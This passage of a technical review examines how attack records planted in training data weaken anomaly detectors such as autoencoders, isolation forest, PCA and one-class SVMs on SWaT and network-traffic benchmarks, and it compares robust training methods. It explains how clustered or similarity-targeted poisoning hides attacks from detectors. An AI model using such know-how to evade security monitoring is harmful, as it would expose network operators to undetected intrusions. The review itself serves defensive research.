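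LOF flags a row as an outlier when the area around it is much emptier than the areas around its neighbours. When 20 planted attacks lie around a new one, all of them have similarly dense surroundings, so the new attack no longer stands out. ABOD flags a row when all other rows lie in roughly the same direction from it. Planted attacks surround the new attack, so it has neighbours in many directions, as a normal row does.

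Using more neighbours offers some protection. In *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a version of KNN on data with a single feature and show that it can mistake a cluster of anomalies for normal data when k, the number of neighbours, is too small. When k is much larger than the cluster, most of an anomaly's neighbours are normal rows, and the anomaly stands out if it is far enough from them. But a larger k also means that a single anomaly must be farther from the normal data to be detected. In the SWaT example, hiding the long event would become difficult only with k well above 320, and at a 10% budget the event would have about 2,900 planted rows.

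The random split probably exaggerates these losses. Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that it can put readings from consecutive seconds in different portions of the data. A plant changes little in one second, so an attack row planted in the training data may be almost identical to a test row from the same attack. The experiment therefore measures how well a detector recognises an attack after training on other moments of that attack labelled as normal. A new attack on different equipment might still stand out.

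Similarity-targeted injection seriously harmed these detectors mainly at 10% contamination, probably because the supply of attack rows is limited. At 1%, it uses the closest 7% of the available attack rows, which may come from only a few events. At 10%, it uses 72% of them and so includes most kinds of attack, much as a random sample would.

### Detectors that summarise the whole training set

PCA, the linear autoencoder described earlier, lost at most 0.045 in F1. The neural autoencoder's F1 was 0.054 higher than PCA's with clean training data, but it fell to about 0.57 under random injection at 10%, while PCA's stayed at or above 0.77.

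In the linear theory, attacks displace a normal direction only if they add enough variance, and the SWaT attacks may not have done so. After rescaling, most features range from 0 to 1, so a pump that runs half the time has a variance of 0.25. At a 10% budget, the long event would make up about 5.9% of the training rows. If it shifted one feature by 0.3, it would add about 0.005 to that feature's variance, which is a fiftieth of the pump's variance. This PCA model keeps 90% of the total variance, so it could leave out such a direction and still detect the attack.

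Larger shifts could change the result. Ozbek and colleagues also cite a 2009 study, *ANTIDOTE*, in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors, so PCA's stability on SWaT does not make it safe against an attacker who can choose the planted data.

HBOS builds a histogram of each feature and scores a row by adding up how rare its values are, on a logarithmic scale. If a reading occurs in 0.1% of normal rows and planted attacks raise its share to 6%, its contribution to the score falls from 6.9 to 2.8, using natural logarithms. A reading found in half of all rows contributes only 0.7, so the attack still looks unusual. But this simple method ignores how features vary together, and it missed 34% of attack rows even after training on clean data.

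CBLOF sorts rows into eight clusters and lost up to 0.182. Planted attacks can pull the centre of a normal cluster towards them or form their own cluster. MCD's loss of 0.126 is more surprising, because MCD estimates the centre and spread from the most compact part of the data, which should exclude many planted attacks. Its clean false-negative rate varied more between seeds than any other detector's, with a standard deviation of 0.056, so three seeds give only a rough estimate of its loss.

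### Why isolation forest uses small samples

Isolation forest was the only detector whose average F1 never fell. It builds many trees, each of which repeatedly splits the rows at a random value of one feature until every row is alone. An unusual row tends to need few splits. In the benchmark, each of the 100 trees used only 256 training rows. On average, a tree would contain about 2.5 planted attacks at a 1% budget and 23 at 10%.

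The number matters because similar attacks make one another harder to isolate, an effect called masking. Zheng and colleagues derive an exact formula for the average number of splits when the data have one feature. For n points in increasing order, the average for point xᵢ is

h(xᵢ) = Σⱼ₌₂ⁱ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) + Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ⁿ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ).

Each term is the width of one gap divided by the distance from xᵢ to the far side of that gap. With 20 normal points spaced 1 apart and a single anomaly 50 away from the nearest, the anomaly needs 1.3 splits on average, while every normal point needs at least 4.3. If there are ten anomalies instead, also spaced 1 apart, those in the middle of their group need 5.6 splits. The normal point farthest from the anomalies needs only 4.4, so it looks more anomalous than they do.

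A sample that included only one or two of the ten anomalies would avoid most of this masking. Liu, Ting and Zhou, in *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, give this as one reason for sampling. According to Zheng and colleagues, the gap needed to detect every member of a cluster at the edge of the data grows with the square of the cluster's size. Halving the number of anomalies in the sample would therefore cut the required gap to about a quarter, other things being equal.

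Sampling reduces the number of planted attacks per tree but leaves their share of the data unchanged, so it cannot prevent masking when attacks are both common and tightly clustered. Pelletier (2024) proves in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* that, with large samples, isolation forest tolerates sparse anomalies in otherwise normal training data but fails to detect dense clusters of them.

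Isolation forest was perfectly stable on SWaT, but it missed 42% of attack rows even after clean training, more than any other detector. It may have caught only the most extreme attacks, which would be the hardest to hide. An operator who is fairly sure the data are clean would miss considerably more attacks by choosing it over the autoencoder.

### One-class SVM and Deep SVDD

A one-class SVM draws a boundary around most of the training data. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, do this by mapping each row xᵢ to a point Φ(xᵢ) in a new space and separating most of the points from the origin. The method minimises

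½‖w‖² + (1/νℓ) Σ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here ℓ is the number of training rows, w and ρ define the boundary, and ξᵢ measures how far row i falls outside it. The engineer chooses ν between 0 and 1. Schölkopf and colleagues prove that at most a fraction ν of the training rows can fall outside the boundary.

Ozbek and colleagues trained their SVM on 50,000 rows with ν = 0.01, so at most 500 rows could lie outside the boundary. At a 1% budget, the roughly 495 planted attacks could in principle all lie outside it. At a 10% budget, there would be about 4,545 attacks, so at least 4,045 would have to lie on or inside it.

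The parameter also limits the influence of each row. The score of a new row is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training rows. The weights add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νℓ). Together, the 495 attacks could carry at most 2% of the weight with ν = 0.5, but up to 99% with ν = 0.01. In a small example by Schölkopf and colleagues, two stray points had almost no influence on the boundary at ν = 0.5 but clearly affected it at 0.1.

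The SVM's F1 nevertheless fell by no more than 0.068 on SWaT. For this detector, a higher score means more normal. Training rows that carry weight lie on or outside the boundary, so they score at most ρ, while rows well inside it score higher. An attack that pulls the boundary outwards may therefore still score lower than most normal rows. Ozbek and colleagues set the threshold with clean labels, so they could place it where it best separated the two classes, regardless of ρ.

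This protection weakens when attacks cluster. *Data Depth as a Risk* (2025) tested an SVM on 200 points drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve centred at (−1, −1), with 10% of them replaced by a group around (2, 2). Even with ν set above the true contamination ratio, the SVM gave high scores to both the planted group and the empty region between the two groups. The protection also depends on the width of the similarity function. When Schölkopf and colleagues reduced the width from 0.5 to 0.1 in their example, the method treated the stray points as part of the data even at ν = 0.5.

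Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) replaces the fixed mapping with a neural network and uses the squared distance between the network's output and a chosen centre as the anomaly score. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) groups it with other methods designed to enclose all normal samples. Its loss, like an autoencoder's, treats attacks and normal rows alike, so training also pulls planted attacks towards the centre and makes them look normal.

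In a simple linear case, contamination does the same damage as in the earlier autoencoder example. The network outputs one number, a weighted sum of the inputs, and the centre is the average output. The weight vector must have a fixed length, because otherwise setting all the weights to zero would put every row at the centre. Training then finds the direction along which the data vary least.

In the earlier example, normal records had variances of 4, 1 and 0.01, and attacks were shifted by 5 along x₃. When trained on clean data, Deep SVDD measures x₃, so normal records score 0.01 on average and attacks score 25.01. Once contamination exceeds 4.13%, x₃ varies more than x₂. Deep SVDD then stops measuring x₃ and measures x₂ instead, so both classes score 1 on average. The autoencoder failed at the same level of contamination because it began to copy x₃. Neither Ozbek and colleagues nor Nkashama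 and colleagues tested Deep SVDD, and this calculation doesn't show how large the loss would be in practice.

### Network traffic

Two years before the SWaT benchmark, Nkashama and colleagues measured how contamination affected six deep detectors, including a plain autoencoder, on network traffic. They reserved 20% or 40% of the attacks for contamination, so adding some of them to the training set did not alter the test set. Unlike some other researchers, they also kept the number of normal training records fixed. They repeated each test 20 times with new data splits and starting weights.

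KDDCUP contains simulated military network traffic, and NSL-KDD is a revised version of KDDCUP without the duplicate records. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is a newer dataset of 16 million records. The table gives the plain autoencoder's average F1 in percent, with precision and recall in brackets.

| α | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8 (88.8, 99.4) | 94.2 (95.3, 93.2) | 60.2 (61.9, 59.5) |
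| 5% | 82.7 (79.6, 86.4) | 83.9 (82.6, 85.5) | 42.2 (39.5, 45.9) |
| 8% | 71.4 (68.5, 75.1) | 82.4 (80.2, 84.8) | 28.3 (25.8, 31.6) |
| 12% | 69.9 (69.0, 71.4) | 81.3 (79.7, 83.1) | 23.4 (21.0, 26.6) |

Precision and recall both fell on every dataset. On KDDCUP, the false-negative rate rose from 0.6% to 28.6%. On NSL-KDD, about four fifths of the total loss in F1 had occurred by α = 5%, compared with about half on the other two datasets.

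*Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, explains that 80% of the KDDCUP records are attacks, so the researchers swapped the labels so that the majority class counted as normal. The autoencoder therefore learned mainly from attack traffic, and the "attacks" it had to find were normal connections. The 2024 paper has the same class proportions and autoencoder results for KDDCUP, so the swap almost certainly applies there too. The experiment still tests how a minority class in the training data affects detection, but it provides little evidence about detecting real intrusions.

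The losses were worst on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which is closer to the practical problem. The 2022 paper used half of the normal records for training. With the same split, attacks would make up 20% to 25% of the test set. At α = 12%, only 21% of the records the autoencoder flagged were attacks, so it did no better than picking records at random. Flagging every record would have given an F1 between 33% and 39%, well above the autoencoder's 23.4%. Nkashama and colleagues think this dataset is difficult because some attacks resemble normal traffic, especially infiltration, in which the attacker operates from inside the network.

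Contamination also made the results more variable. On KDDCUP, the standard deviation of F1 across the 20 runs rose from 0.1 percentage points on clean data to 8.3 at α = 5%. A single training run might therefore show little damage or a much larger loss than average. This variability is also a reason to treat averages over three seeds with caution.

Losses among the other deep detectors in the study varied as much as those among the simpler ones on SWaT. DAGMM combines an autoencoder with a density model made of several bell curves, and its F1 on KDDCUP fell from 93.8% to 40.7% at α = 12%. Nkashama and colleagues explain that planted records influence the estimated density, which can leave normal records in regions to which the model assigns low probability. NeuTraLAD, which compares learned transformations of each record, had the best clean F1 of the six detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but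 its score fell from 61.7% to 24.8%. DSEBM, the energy-based detector, lost only 1.1 points on that dataset, but its clean F1 was just 32.9%, so it had little performance to lose, like isolation forest on SWaT. The researchers propose an autoencoder with a constrained code as a remedy, and it generally lost less than the plain one.

In another early experiment, Bovenzi, Foggia and colleagues (2022) compared a shallow autoencoder, a deep one and the ensemble from Kitsune on traffic from internet-connected devices (*Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection Models*). All three had an F1 of about 97% after clean training, with false alarms on 1% of normal traffic. With 0.5% contamination, F1 fell to as little as about 20% for the shallow autoencoder and the ensemble. The deep autoencoder's F1 was still above 50% with 10% contamination. This result is evidence against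 using depth alone to predict vulnerability, because a deeper network should fit the attacks more easily.

### Contamination with one kind of attack

The experiments so far mixed many kinds of attack, which hides how contamination affects the detection of each one. In 2022, Nkashama and colleagues also examined the attacks separately on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, using an autoencoder with a penalty on the size of its latent code. As the linear theory allows, with 5% mixed contamination the autoencoder recognised less of the benign traffic but caught more infiltration and SQL injection, an attack that sends malicious commands to a database.

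The researchers then contaminated the training data with one kind of attack at a time, at α = 1%. Flooding attacks from many machines lowered the overall F1 from 63% to 57%, and attacks in the dataset's separate denial-of-service class lowered it to 50%. Traffic from a botnet, a group of infected computers under an attacker's control, lowered it to 53% and stopped the autoencoder from detecting any botnet traffic.

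An F1 of 53% hides that complete failure because it averages over all the attacks in the test set. It also understates how serious the contamination is for the attack concerned. An intruder whose traffic makes up 1% of the training data may care only whether the detector can recognise that traffic later. To measure this risk, an experiment has to plant one kind of attack in the training data and report how often the detector misses that kind.

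## Why some studies find autoencoders robust to contamination

Several studies have mixed anomalies into an autoencoder's training data and found that detection suffered little. Some used low contamination ratios or metrics that obscure missed attacks. Others used networks with little spare capacity, or anomalies that were hard to detect even after training on clean data. No single explanation covers all the results, and few of the experiments varied anything except the contamination ratio.

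### Small losses in particle physics

Physicists use autoencoders to look for unknown particles among ordinary collisions. Real collision data may already contain those particles, so physicists want to know whether an autoencoder can still find them after training on such data. *Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders* (Farina, Nakai and Shih, 2018) tested this with simulated jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. Each jet was an image of 1,369 pixels, which the autoencoder compressed to six numbers. Jets from light quarks and gluons served as normal data, and jets from top quarks as anomalies.

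Farina and colleagues set the threshold of their convolutional autoencoder (a design suited to images) to flag 1% of normal jets. It flagged 19% of top jets after clean training, and about 10% when top jets made up 10% of the training data. They call the performance "barely degraded", although the network lost nearly half of its detections. Their standard makes sense for a physicist, because top jets are still ten times as common among the flagged jets as among all jets. A security team would see the false-negative rate rise from 81% to about 90%. *Adversarially-trained autoencoders for robust unsupervised new physics searches* (2019) also reports little effect until the contamination became "unrealistically large".

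*Nanosecond anomaly detection with decision trees* (Roche, Bayer and colleagues, 2024) tested heavier contamination on a detector designed for a trigger, the electronics that decide almost instantly which collisions to keep. In simulations, a conventional trigger kept 2.2% of the target events, which were rare Higgs boson decays. The new detector, keeping ordinary collisions at the same rate, kept 6.1% of the target events after clean training. When Higgs decays made up 33% of its training data, it kept roughly 4.4%. That was more than a quarter fewer than after clean training, but still about twice as many as the conventional trigger kept.

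That detector uses 30 decision trees rather than a neural network. Each tree sorts a collision into a bin and outputs the median of the training data in that bin. Suppose a third of the records in a bin are anomalies with a value of 5, and the normal values lie close to 0. The mean, which minimises squared error, is about 1.67, but the median is still close to 0. Anomalies therefore have little effect on a bin's output until they make up about half of its records, though they can still do harm where a tree puts them in a separate bin. The 33% result is weak evidence about neural networks that minimise squared error, because they lack this protection.

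### Network traffic with few attacks

Wong and Emanuello concluded in 2021 that their autoencoder was robust to contamination. They tested contamination ratios of only about 0.75% and 1.5%, because they expected malicious activity to make up less than 1% of the records in a company network. At those ratios, they saw the small losses described earlier, and they called the results preliminary.

Their performance measure also makes the harm from contamination look small. They call it F1, but it is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of benign flows passed, at the best threshold. In the earlier example with two bell curves, contamination lowers this measure only from 0.98 to 0.89, while the false-negative rate at 1% false alarms rises from 4.7% to 43%.

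In 2020, *Can't Boil This Frog* similarly reported that an autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in SWaT, an industrial water treatment dataset.

The physics studies and Wong and Emanuello also avoided setting the threshold from contaminated data. The physicists fixed the share of normal events that the detector flags, and Wong and Emanuello used labels to find the best threshold. Their results therefore measure how well the network ranks inputs and exclude the extra misses that a threshold set from contaminated data would cause.

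A trigger can avoid much of this problem because its operators can limit how many events it keeps per second. Analysts can do the same by checking a fixed number of cases a day. If anomalies are rare in the current data, such a limit sets the false-alarm rate almost exactly, whatever the training data contained.

### Retraining on traffic that the detector has passed

Some detectors retrain regularly because normal traffic changes. Madani and Vlajic (2018), in *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Contamination*, studied what happens when such a detector chooses its own training data. Madani and Vlajic's conference slides describe the procedure:

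1. Train the detector on normal records.
2. Run it on a new mixture of normal records and attacks, and measure how well it separates them.
3. Select records that it confidently classified as normal and add them to the training data.
4. Retrain the detector and repeat the process from step 2.

A missed attack contaminates the training data for the next round, while a false alarm keeps a useful new example of normal behaviour out of it.

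Madani and Vlajic used an autoencoder with a bottleneck of 10 units between two layers of 50. They trained it on 812,814 normal records from NSL-KDD and tested it on 47,911 normal records and 29,378 attacks. It was over 15% more accurate than a detector based on PCA, and its detection rate was steadier over the rounds. Contamination stayed just under 2%.

That 2% is hard to interpret because it depends on how much clean data the new records were added to. If Madani and Vlajic added the records from one test to the original training set, the autoencoder could have missed more than half of the attacks with contamination still below 2%.

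The ratio also depends on the detector's performance. Suppose 5% of new traffic consists of attacks, and the detector flags 1% of normal records. If it retrains only on the traffic it passed, α is 0.5% when it misses 10% of the attacks, 2.6% when it misses 50%, and 5% when it misses them all. A good detector therefore keeps its training data fairly clean, but a poor one can miss more attacks after retraining on those it missed before.

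This may explain why Madani and Vlajic found the autoencoder more robust than PCA in 2018, while Ozbek and colleagues, including Madani, found the reverse on SWaT in 2026. In the 2018 experiment, the less accurate PCA detector probably let more attacks into its own training set. The SWaT benchmark planted the same amount of attack data in both detectors' training sets, so it is the better test of how each responds to a given amount of contamination. The 2018 experiment is closer to how a detector that retrains itself operates, because such a detector also has to keep attacks out of its training set.

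The attacks also differed. In 2018, only attacks that resembled normal traffic could enter the training data, and the network learns little from attacks it already reconstructs well. Random injection on SWaT, by contrast, also added obvious attacks.

### Contamination ratio and distance

Low contamination ratios help explain the results of Wong and Emanuello and of Madani and Vlajic, but they can't explain the whole disagreement. Bovenzi and colleagues found that 0.5% contamination could cut a shallow autoencoder's F1 from about 97% to 20%, while Farina and colleagues' network lost less at 10% contamination.

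Part of this difference may come from how far the anomalies lie from the normal data. In the linear theory, attacks that lie close enough to the normal data may never displace a normal direction, whatever the ratio. Top jets resemble ordinary jets so closely that the network flagged only 19% of them even after clean training. This similarity may also keep them from changing what the network learns.

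Network traffic seems to show the opposite pattern. Nkashama and colleagues found that a plain autoencoder lost more performance to contamination on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where some attacks resemble normal traffic, than on KDDCUP, where most attacks look distinct from it. They judged the resemblance from two-dimensional maps of the data, which can distort distances. The datasets also differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance.

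### Spare capacity

Farina and colleagues chose a bottleneck of six because the error hardly improved beyond that size, so their autoencoder probably had little spare capacity. Madani and Vlajic also used a narrow bottleneck, with 10 units. The autoencoder that Ozbek and colleagues trained on SWaT had no narrow bottleneck. This difference fits the theory, although the studies also used different data and attacks.

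Nkashama and colleagues came closer to a direct test in 2024. They trained a plain autoencoder and one with a penalty on its code, using the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z − c‖²,

where z is the code, c is a centre that the network learns, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls all the codes towards the centre. The table gives the average F1 in percent.

| Dataset | Plain, clean | Plain, α = 12% | Penalised, clean | Penalised, α = 12% |
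|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP | 93.8 | 69.9 | 94.7 | 93.3 |
| NSL-KDD | 94.2 | 81.3 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 60.2 | 23.4 | 63.0 | 42.0 |

The penalised network lost much less on every dataset, but lower capacity may not be the reason. If the encoder moves every code ten times closer to the centre and the decoder reverses the change, the reconstructions stay the same but the penalty falls to a hundredth of its value. The penalty therefore limits capacity only if something else, such as short training, prevents this rescaling.

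The description of the networks is also inconsistent. In 2022, Nkashama and colleagues wrote that their autoencoder already had a penalty on the size of its code. Its results exactly match those of the 2024 paper's penalised network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but those of the plain network on KDDCUP. If the 2022 description is correct for KDDCUP, a penalty that pulls codes towards zero did not prevent a 24-point loss. The benefit in the 2024 paper would then have to come from the learned centre or some other change.

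Results on botnet traffic give the idea some further support. In *Robust anomaly detection methods for contamination network data*, Nguyễn, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested a shrink autoencoder, which also pulls codes together, on four scenarios from the CTU13 dataset. Its codes were often less sensitive to contamination than those from PCA or from a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove noise added to its inputs.

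### Training length

A network that stops training early may not have time to learn the attacks. Farina and colleagues stopped training their convolutional network once the loss had failed to improve for three passes through the data. They also found that smaller batches, which give more updates per pass, led to overtraining and worse detection. Beggel and colleagues trained for 10,000 passes, and by the end their network copied anomalies about as well as normal images.

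Continued training could also help a detector that retrains itself. Madani and Vlajic note in their slides that an existing autoencoder can learn from new records without starting again. Its weights already allow it to reproduce normal traffic, and in Kim and Kim's theory and simulations, starting with such weights prolongs the period in which normal records have lower errors than outliers. This would apply to the 2018 results only if Madani and Vlajic retrained the network this way and kept each round short.

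Early stopping does not guarantee robustness. Ozbek and colleagues also used it, training for at most 100 passes and stopping after 15 without improvement, and their autoencoder still lost about a third of its F1. It is unknown whether stopping sooner would have helped. The physics and SWaT experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of training length.

### Whether learning one attack hides another

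Contaminating the training data with one kind of attack may weaken the detector only against that kind, so a study that tests it on other kinds could find little damage.

Wong and Emanuello contaminated the training data only with exploits, which take advantage of software flaws. They tested the detector on exploits and on fuzzers, which send a program large amounts of random input to make it fail. Contamination harmed the detection of exploits more than that of fuzzers. Detection of fuzzers got slightly worse at 0.75% contamination and better at 1.5%, an improvement they attribute to chance.

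The 2022 experiments by Nkashama and colleagues also suggest that the damage can be specific to certain attacks. The autoencoder that missed all botnet traffic must still have detected other attacks, since its overall F1 was 53%. Mixed contamination improved detection of infiltration and SQL injection, both of which the network had caught less than 40% of the time after clean training, but it also increased false alarms. Both changes could occur if learning to reproduce the planted attacks made the network reproduce some normal patterns less accurately, since any record that depends on those patterns would then have a higher error.

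An attack's class is only a rough guide to whether contamination will make the attack harder to detect. Wong and Emanuello point out that a class such as exploits may contain several quite different groups. A network could learn to reconstruct the few exploits in its training data but reconstruct others less accurately than it would have without contamination, which would make those others easier to detect.

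Differences between planted and tested attacks can't explain the physics results, because Farina et al. and Roche et al. planted and tested the same kind of anomaly. The random split in the SWaT benchmark makes carry-over even more likely. To measure carry-over properly, researchers would need to plant each kind of attack in turn and report the detection rate for every kind at the same false-alarm rate.

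### Scattered anomalies and steeper losses

The effect of contamination can vary even within one dataset. Donné and colleagues trained autoencoders on the Server Machine Dataset, which contains 38 measurements from each of 28 computers. As they raised α from 4.5% to 61.2%, AUPRC fell by 29% on average, but on some machines it hardly changed. They looked for an explanation in how tightly the anomalies cluster, which they measured by normalised clusteredness:

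NC = (average distance between two normal samples) / (average distance between two anomalies)

A low NC means that the anomalies are widely scattered compared with the normal data. Donné and colleagues also measured the slope of AUPRC for each machine as contamination increased. AUPRC tended to fall more steeply on machines with more scattered anomalies (r = 0.40, p = 0.03). Performance stayed almost constant on a machine with an NC of 0.53 but fell quickly on one with an NC of 0.33.

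This seems to contradict the linear theory, in which attacks that all point the same way do the most damage. Donné and colleagues suggest that scattered anomalies may broadly distort what the network learns about normal data, while a tight cluster has only a local effect. The effect of scattered anomalies might also extend to more of the anomalies that appear later, because each of those is more likely to lie close to at least one scattered anomaly.

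The correlation is too weak to establish either explanation, and Donné and colleagues also say it does not support a definite conclusion. NC accounts for only 16% of the variation in slopes, and the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.05 to 0.66. The analysis has 30 data points although the dataset covers 28 machines, and with 28 points the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.035. Donné and colleagues also examined NC only after seeing that the machines differed, so the correlation is more likely to be due to chance than if they had predicted it in advance.

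The result could be consistent with the linear theory if the measurements started at too high a contamination level. In the example with three features, the network begins to copy clustered attacks at α = 4.13%, and further contamination makes no difference. An experiment that starts at 4.5% would miss the drop in performance and show no change after it. Some of the machines with clustered anomalies may therefore have looked robust because their detectors had already failed at the lowest contamination level tested. The dataset has labels, so training on only each machine's normal samples would show whether this happened.

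Donné and colleagues raised α by removing normal samples. They had to discard about 97% of them to reach 61.2%, and that shortage may account for some of the drop in performance. It probably doesn't explain the direction of the correlation. A shortage of normal data should do the most harm on machines with varied normal behaviour, which raises NC, so machines with higher NC should have had larger drops.

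A more basic problem is that NC measures how far apart anomalies are but not how many directions they occupy. In one of the earlier linear examples, half of the attacks raise a single feature by about 5 and half lower it by the same amount. In another, each attack moves one of 100 features up or down by 5. With root-mean-square distances, NC is similar in the two cases (0.41 and 0.44), but the network starts to copy the attacks at α = 3.96% in the first and never does in the second. NC also doesn't measure how far the anomalies lie from the normal data, as Donné and colleagues acknowledge. A direct test of the linear prediction would measure how much variance the anomalies add along each principal direction of the normal data and compare it with the variance of the directions that the network keeps.

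## Training methods that give suspected attacks less weight

A plain autoencoder's loss gives attacks the same weight as normal records. Several methods change the loss to limit the damage from contamination, without removing any records from the training set. Most of them identify suspected attacks by their high reconstruction error, so they depend on attacks still having larger errors than normal records when those errors are measured during training.

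### Moving large errors into a separate table

The robust deep autoencoder, which Zhou and Paffenroth introduced in 2017, splits the training data into a part that the network has to copy and a remainder that it can ignore. Let X be the table of training data, with one row per record. The method looks for tables L and S that add up to X and minimise

‖L − L̂‖² + λ‖S‖₁,

where L̂ is the autoencoder's copy of L, and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in S. (The original uses the square root of the first term, but the squared form is easier to work with.) Values in S add nothing to the reconstruction error, but every unit moved there adds λ to the loss. The method therefore assumes that S can be sparse, with most of its entries zero, because attacks are rare and differ sharply from what the network has learned.

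Training alternates between the network and the split:

1. Set S to zero, so that L is the whole training set.
2. Train the autoencoder on L for a while.
3. Compare X with the copy. Wherever they differ by more than λ/2, put the excess over λ/2 into S, and set all other entries of S to zero.
4. Set L to X − S and return to step 2, until the two tables stop changing.

In the earlier linear example, normal records have variances of 4, 1 and 0.01 along x₁, x₂ and x₃, attacks shift x₃ by 5, and a bottleneck of size 2 keeps x₁ and x₂ after clean training. A network in that state outputs about 0 for an attack's x₃, so setting λ = 1 moves 4.5 of the shift into S and leaves 0.5 in L. At α = 5%, the variance along x₃ is about 0.02 in L, compared with 1.20 in the raw data. Because 0.02 is well below x₂'s variance of 1, the network continues to keep x₂ when it trains on L.

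With the split, an attack that the network fails to copy also adds only 4.75 to the loss instead of 25, because the loss grows linearly rather than quadratically once the distance exceeds λ/2. Copying x₃ in place of x₂ therefore lowers the total loss only when α exceeds about 12%, compared with 4.13% for the plain autoencoder.

However, the method can get stuck if the first round of training lasts too long. Suppose that at α = 5% the network has already switched to x₁ and x₃ before the first split. It copies the attacks well, so they stay in L. The large errors are along x₂, where normal records vary, and about 62% of normal records have part of their x₂ value moved into S. This cuts the variance of L along x₂ to 0.19, while the variance along x₃ stays at 1.20. The network therefore keeps x₃ as training continues, and S fills up with normal behaviour.

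The result also depends heavily on λ. In this example, a λ of 10 or more moves almost nothing into S, which leaves a plain autoencoder. Lowering λ below 1 raises the tolerable contamination to at most about 15%, and a very small λ also moves normal variation into S before the network can learn it. The experiments that introduced the method used the λ with the best F1, and finding it requires labels.

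The penalty can also apply to whole records, by adding up the lengths of the rows of S instead of the sizes of its individual entries. If an attack changes twenty features by 0.2 each and λ = 1, no single difference exceeds 0.5, so the entry-by-entry penalty leaves the attack in L. The attack's row of differences has a length of 0.89, which is above 0.5, so the row penalty moves part of it into S.

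Beggel and colleagues report that the method gave significantly better results on handwritten digits when the training set contained anomalies. But the method splits only the training data. In *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2022), Qiu, Li and colleagues object that identifying anomalies this way means training a new model, which they consider impractical in most settings. An operator could instead score later traffic by its ordinary reconstruction error, if the network has not learned to reconstruct the attacks.

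### Dropping the largest errors

A trimmed loss is simpler. Before each update, the training program sorts the records in a batch by error, ignores a fixed share with the largest errors and averages the errors of the rest. An ignored record stays in the training set, so it can count again later if its error falls.

Suppose a batch contains eight web flows, one nightly backup and one flow from a port scan, and the engineer trims the worst 10%. The table shows two possible states of the network, along with the weights from a gentler method described below.

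| Flow | Early error | Trimmed? | Weight | Late error | Trimmed? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.98 | 0.05 | No | 0.98 |
| Web 2 | 0.2 | No | 0.92 | 0.10 | No | 0.88 |
| Web 3 | 0.2 | No | 0.92 | 0.10 | No | 0.88 |
| Web 4 | 0.3 | No | 0.69 | 0.15 | No | 0.50 |
| Web 5 | 0.3 | No | 0.69 | 0.15 | No | 0.50 |
| Web 6 | 0.4 | No | 0.31 | 0.20 | No | 0.12 |
| Web 7 | 0.5 | No | 0.08 | 0.25 | No | 0.02 |
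| Web 8 | 0.6 | No | 0.02 | 0.30 | No | 0.00 |
| Backup | 2.0 | No | 0.00 | 1.80 | Yes | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 9.0 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.10 | No | 0.88 |

Early in training, the scan accounts for 66% of the batch's total error. Trimming removes the scan and lowers the average error from 1.36 to 0.51. The next update improves the copies of the web flows and the backup.

The late errors come from a network that trained for longer before trimming began, on data in which scans were twice as common as backups. As in the earlier example, it learned to copy the scan before the backup. Trimming now drops the backup and keeps the attack. The average error falls from 0.32 to 0.16, so the mistake doesn't show in the loss. Further updates don't train the network on the backup, which will probably have the largest error in the next round too, and the finished detector will raise an alarm every night.

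The engineer also has to guess how much to trim. Trimming less than α leaves some attacks in the loss, while trimming more removes unusual normal records. Even trimming exactly α doesn't match the number of attacks in many batches. At α = 1%, about 28% of random batches of 128 records contain no attack, so trimming one record from any of them removes a normal one.

### Weighting records by their errors

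Kim and colleagues proposed an iterative method in 2023 that gives every record a weight between 0 and 1 and needs no estimate of α. The loss becomes the average of wᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is the error of record i. All weights start at 1. After each round of training, the method computes new weights from the errors:

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(eᵢ − m))).

Here m is the median error, and k sets how steeply the weight falls around it. In the main experiments, k is 4 divided by the distance from the median to the smallest or largest error, whichever is closer. For the early errors in the table, m is 0.35 and the smallest error is 0.25 below it, so k is 16.

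The scan and the backup both get a weight of almost zero, but so does Web 8, an ordinary flow. A record with an error above the median always gets a weight below one half, however clean the data are. The method can therefore handle many attacks even when α is unknown, but it also gives little weight to normal records that are slightly harder to copy. In the late state, the scan gets a weight of 0.88, which is higher than the weights of five of the eight web flows.

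Early mistakes in ranking records can reinforce themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest that when a record has a low weight, the network learns less about how to reconstruct it, so its error stays high and its weight falls further. In one experiment, the weights of normal and anomalous records moved towards opposite ends of the scale over successive rounds. This helps if the first ranking is roughly right, but if a nightly backup is wrongly ranked as suspicious, the same process would keep its weight near zero.

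The method also needs a rule for choosing which round's model to keep. Kim and colleagues count how many records move from one half of the error ranking to the other between rounds, and keep the model from the round with the fewest moves. Across all their detectors and datasets, this rule captured an average of 58.7% of the gain that labels would have allowed. The table gives the AUROC of their autoencoder.

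| Dataset | α | Equal weights | Iterative weights | Best round, chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 31.6% | 0.620 | 0.702 | 0.711 |
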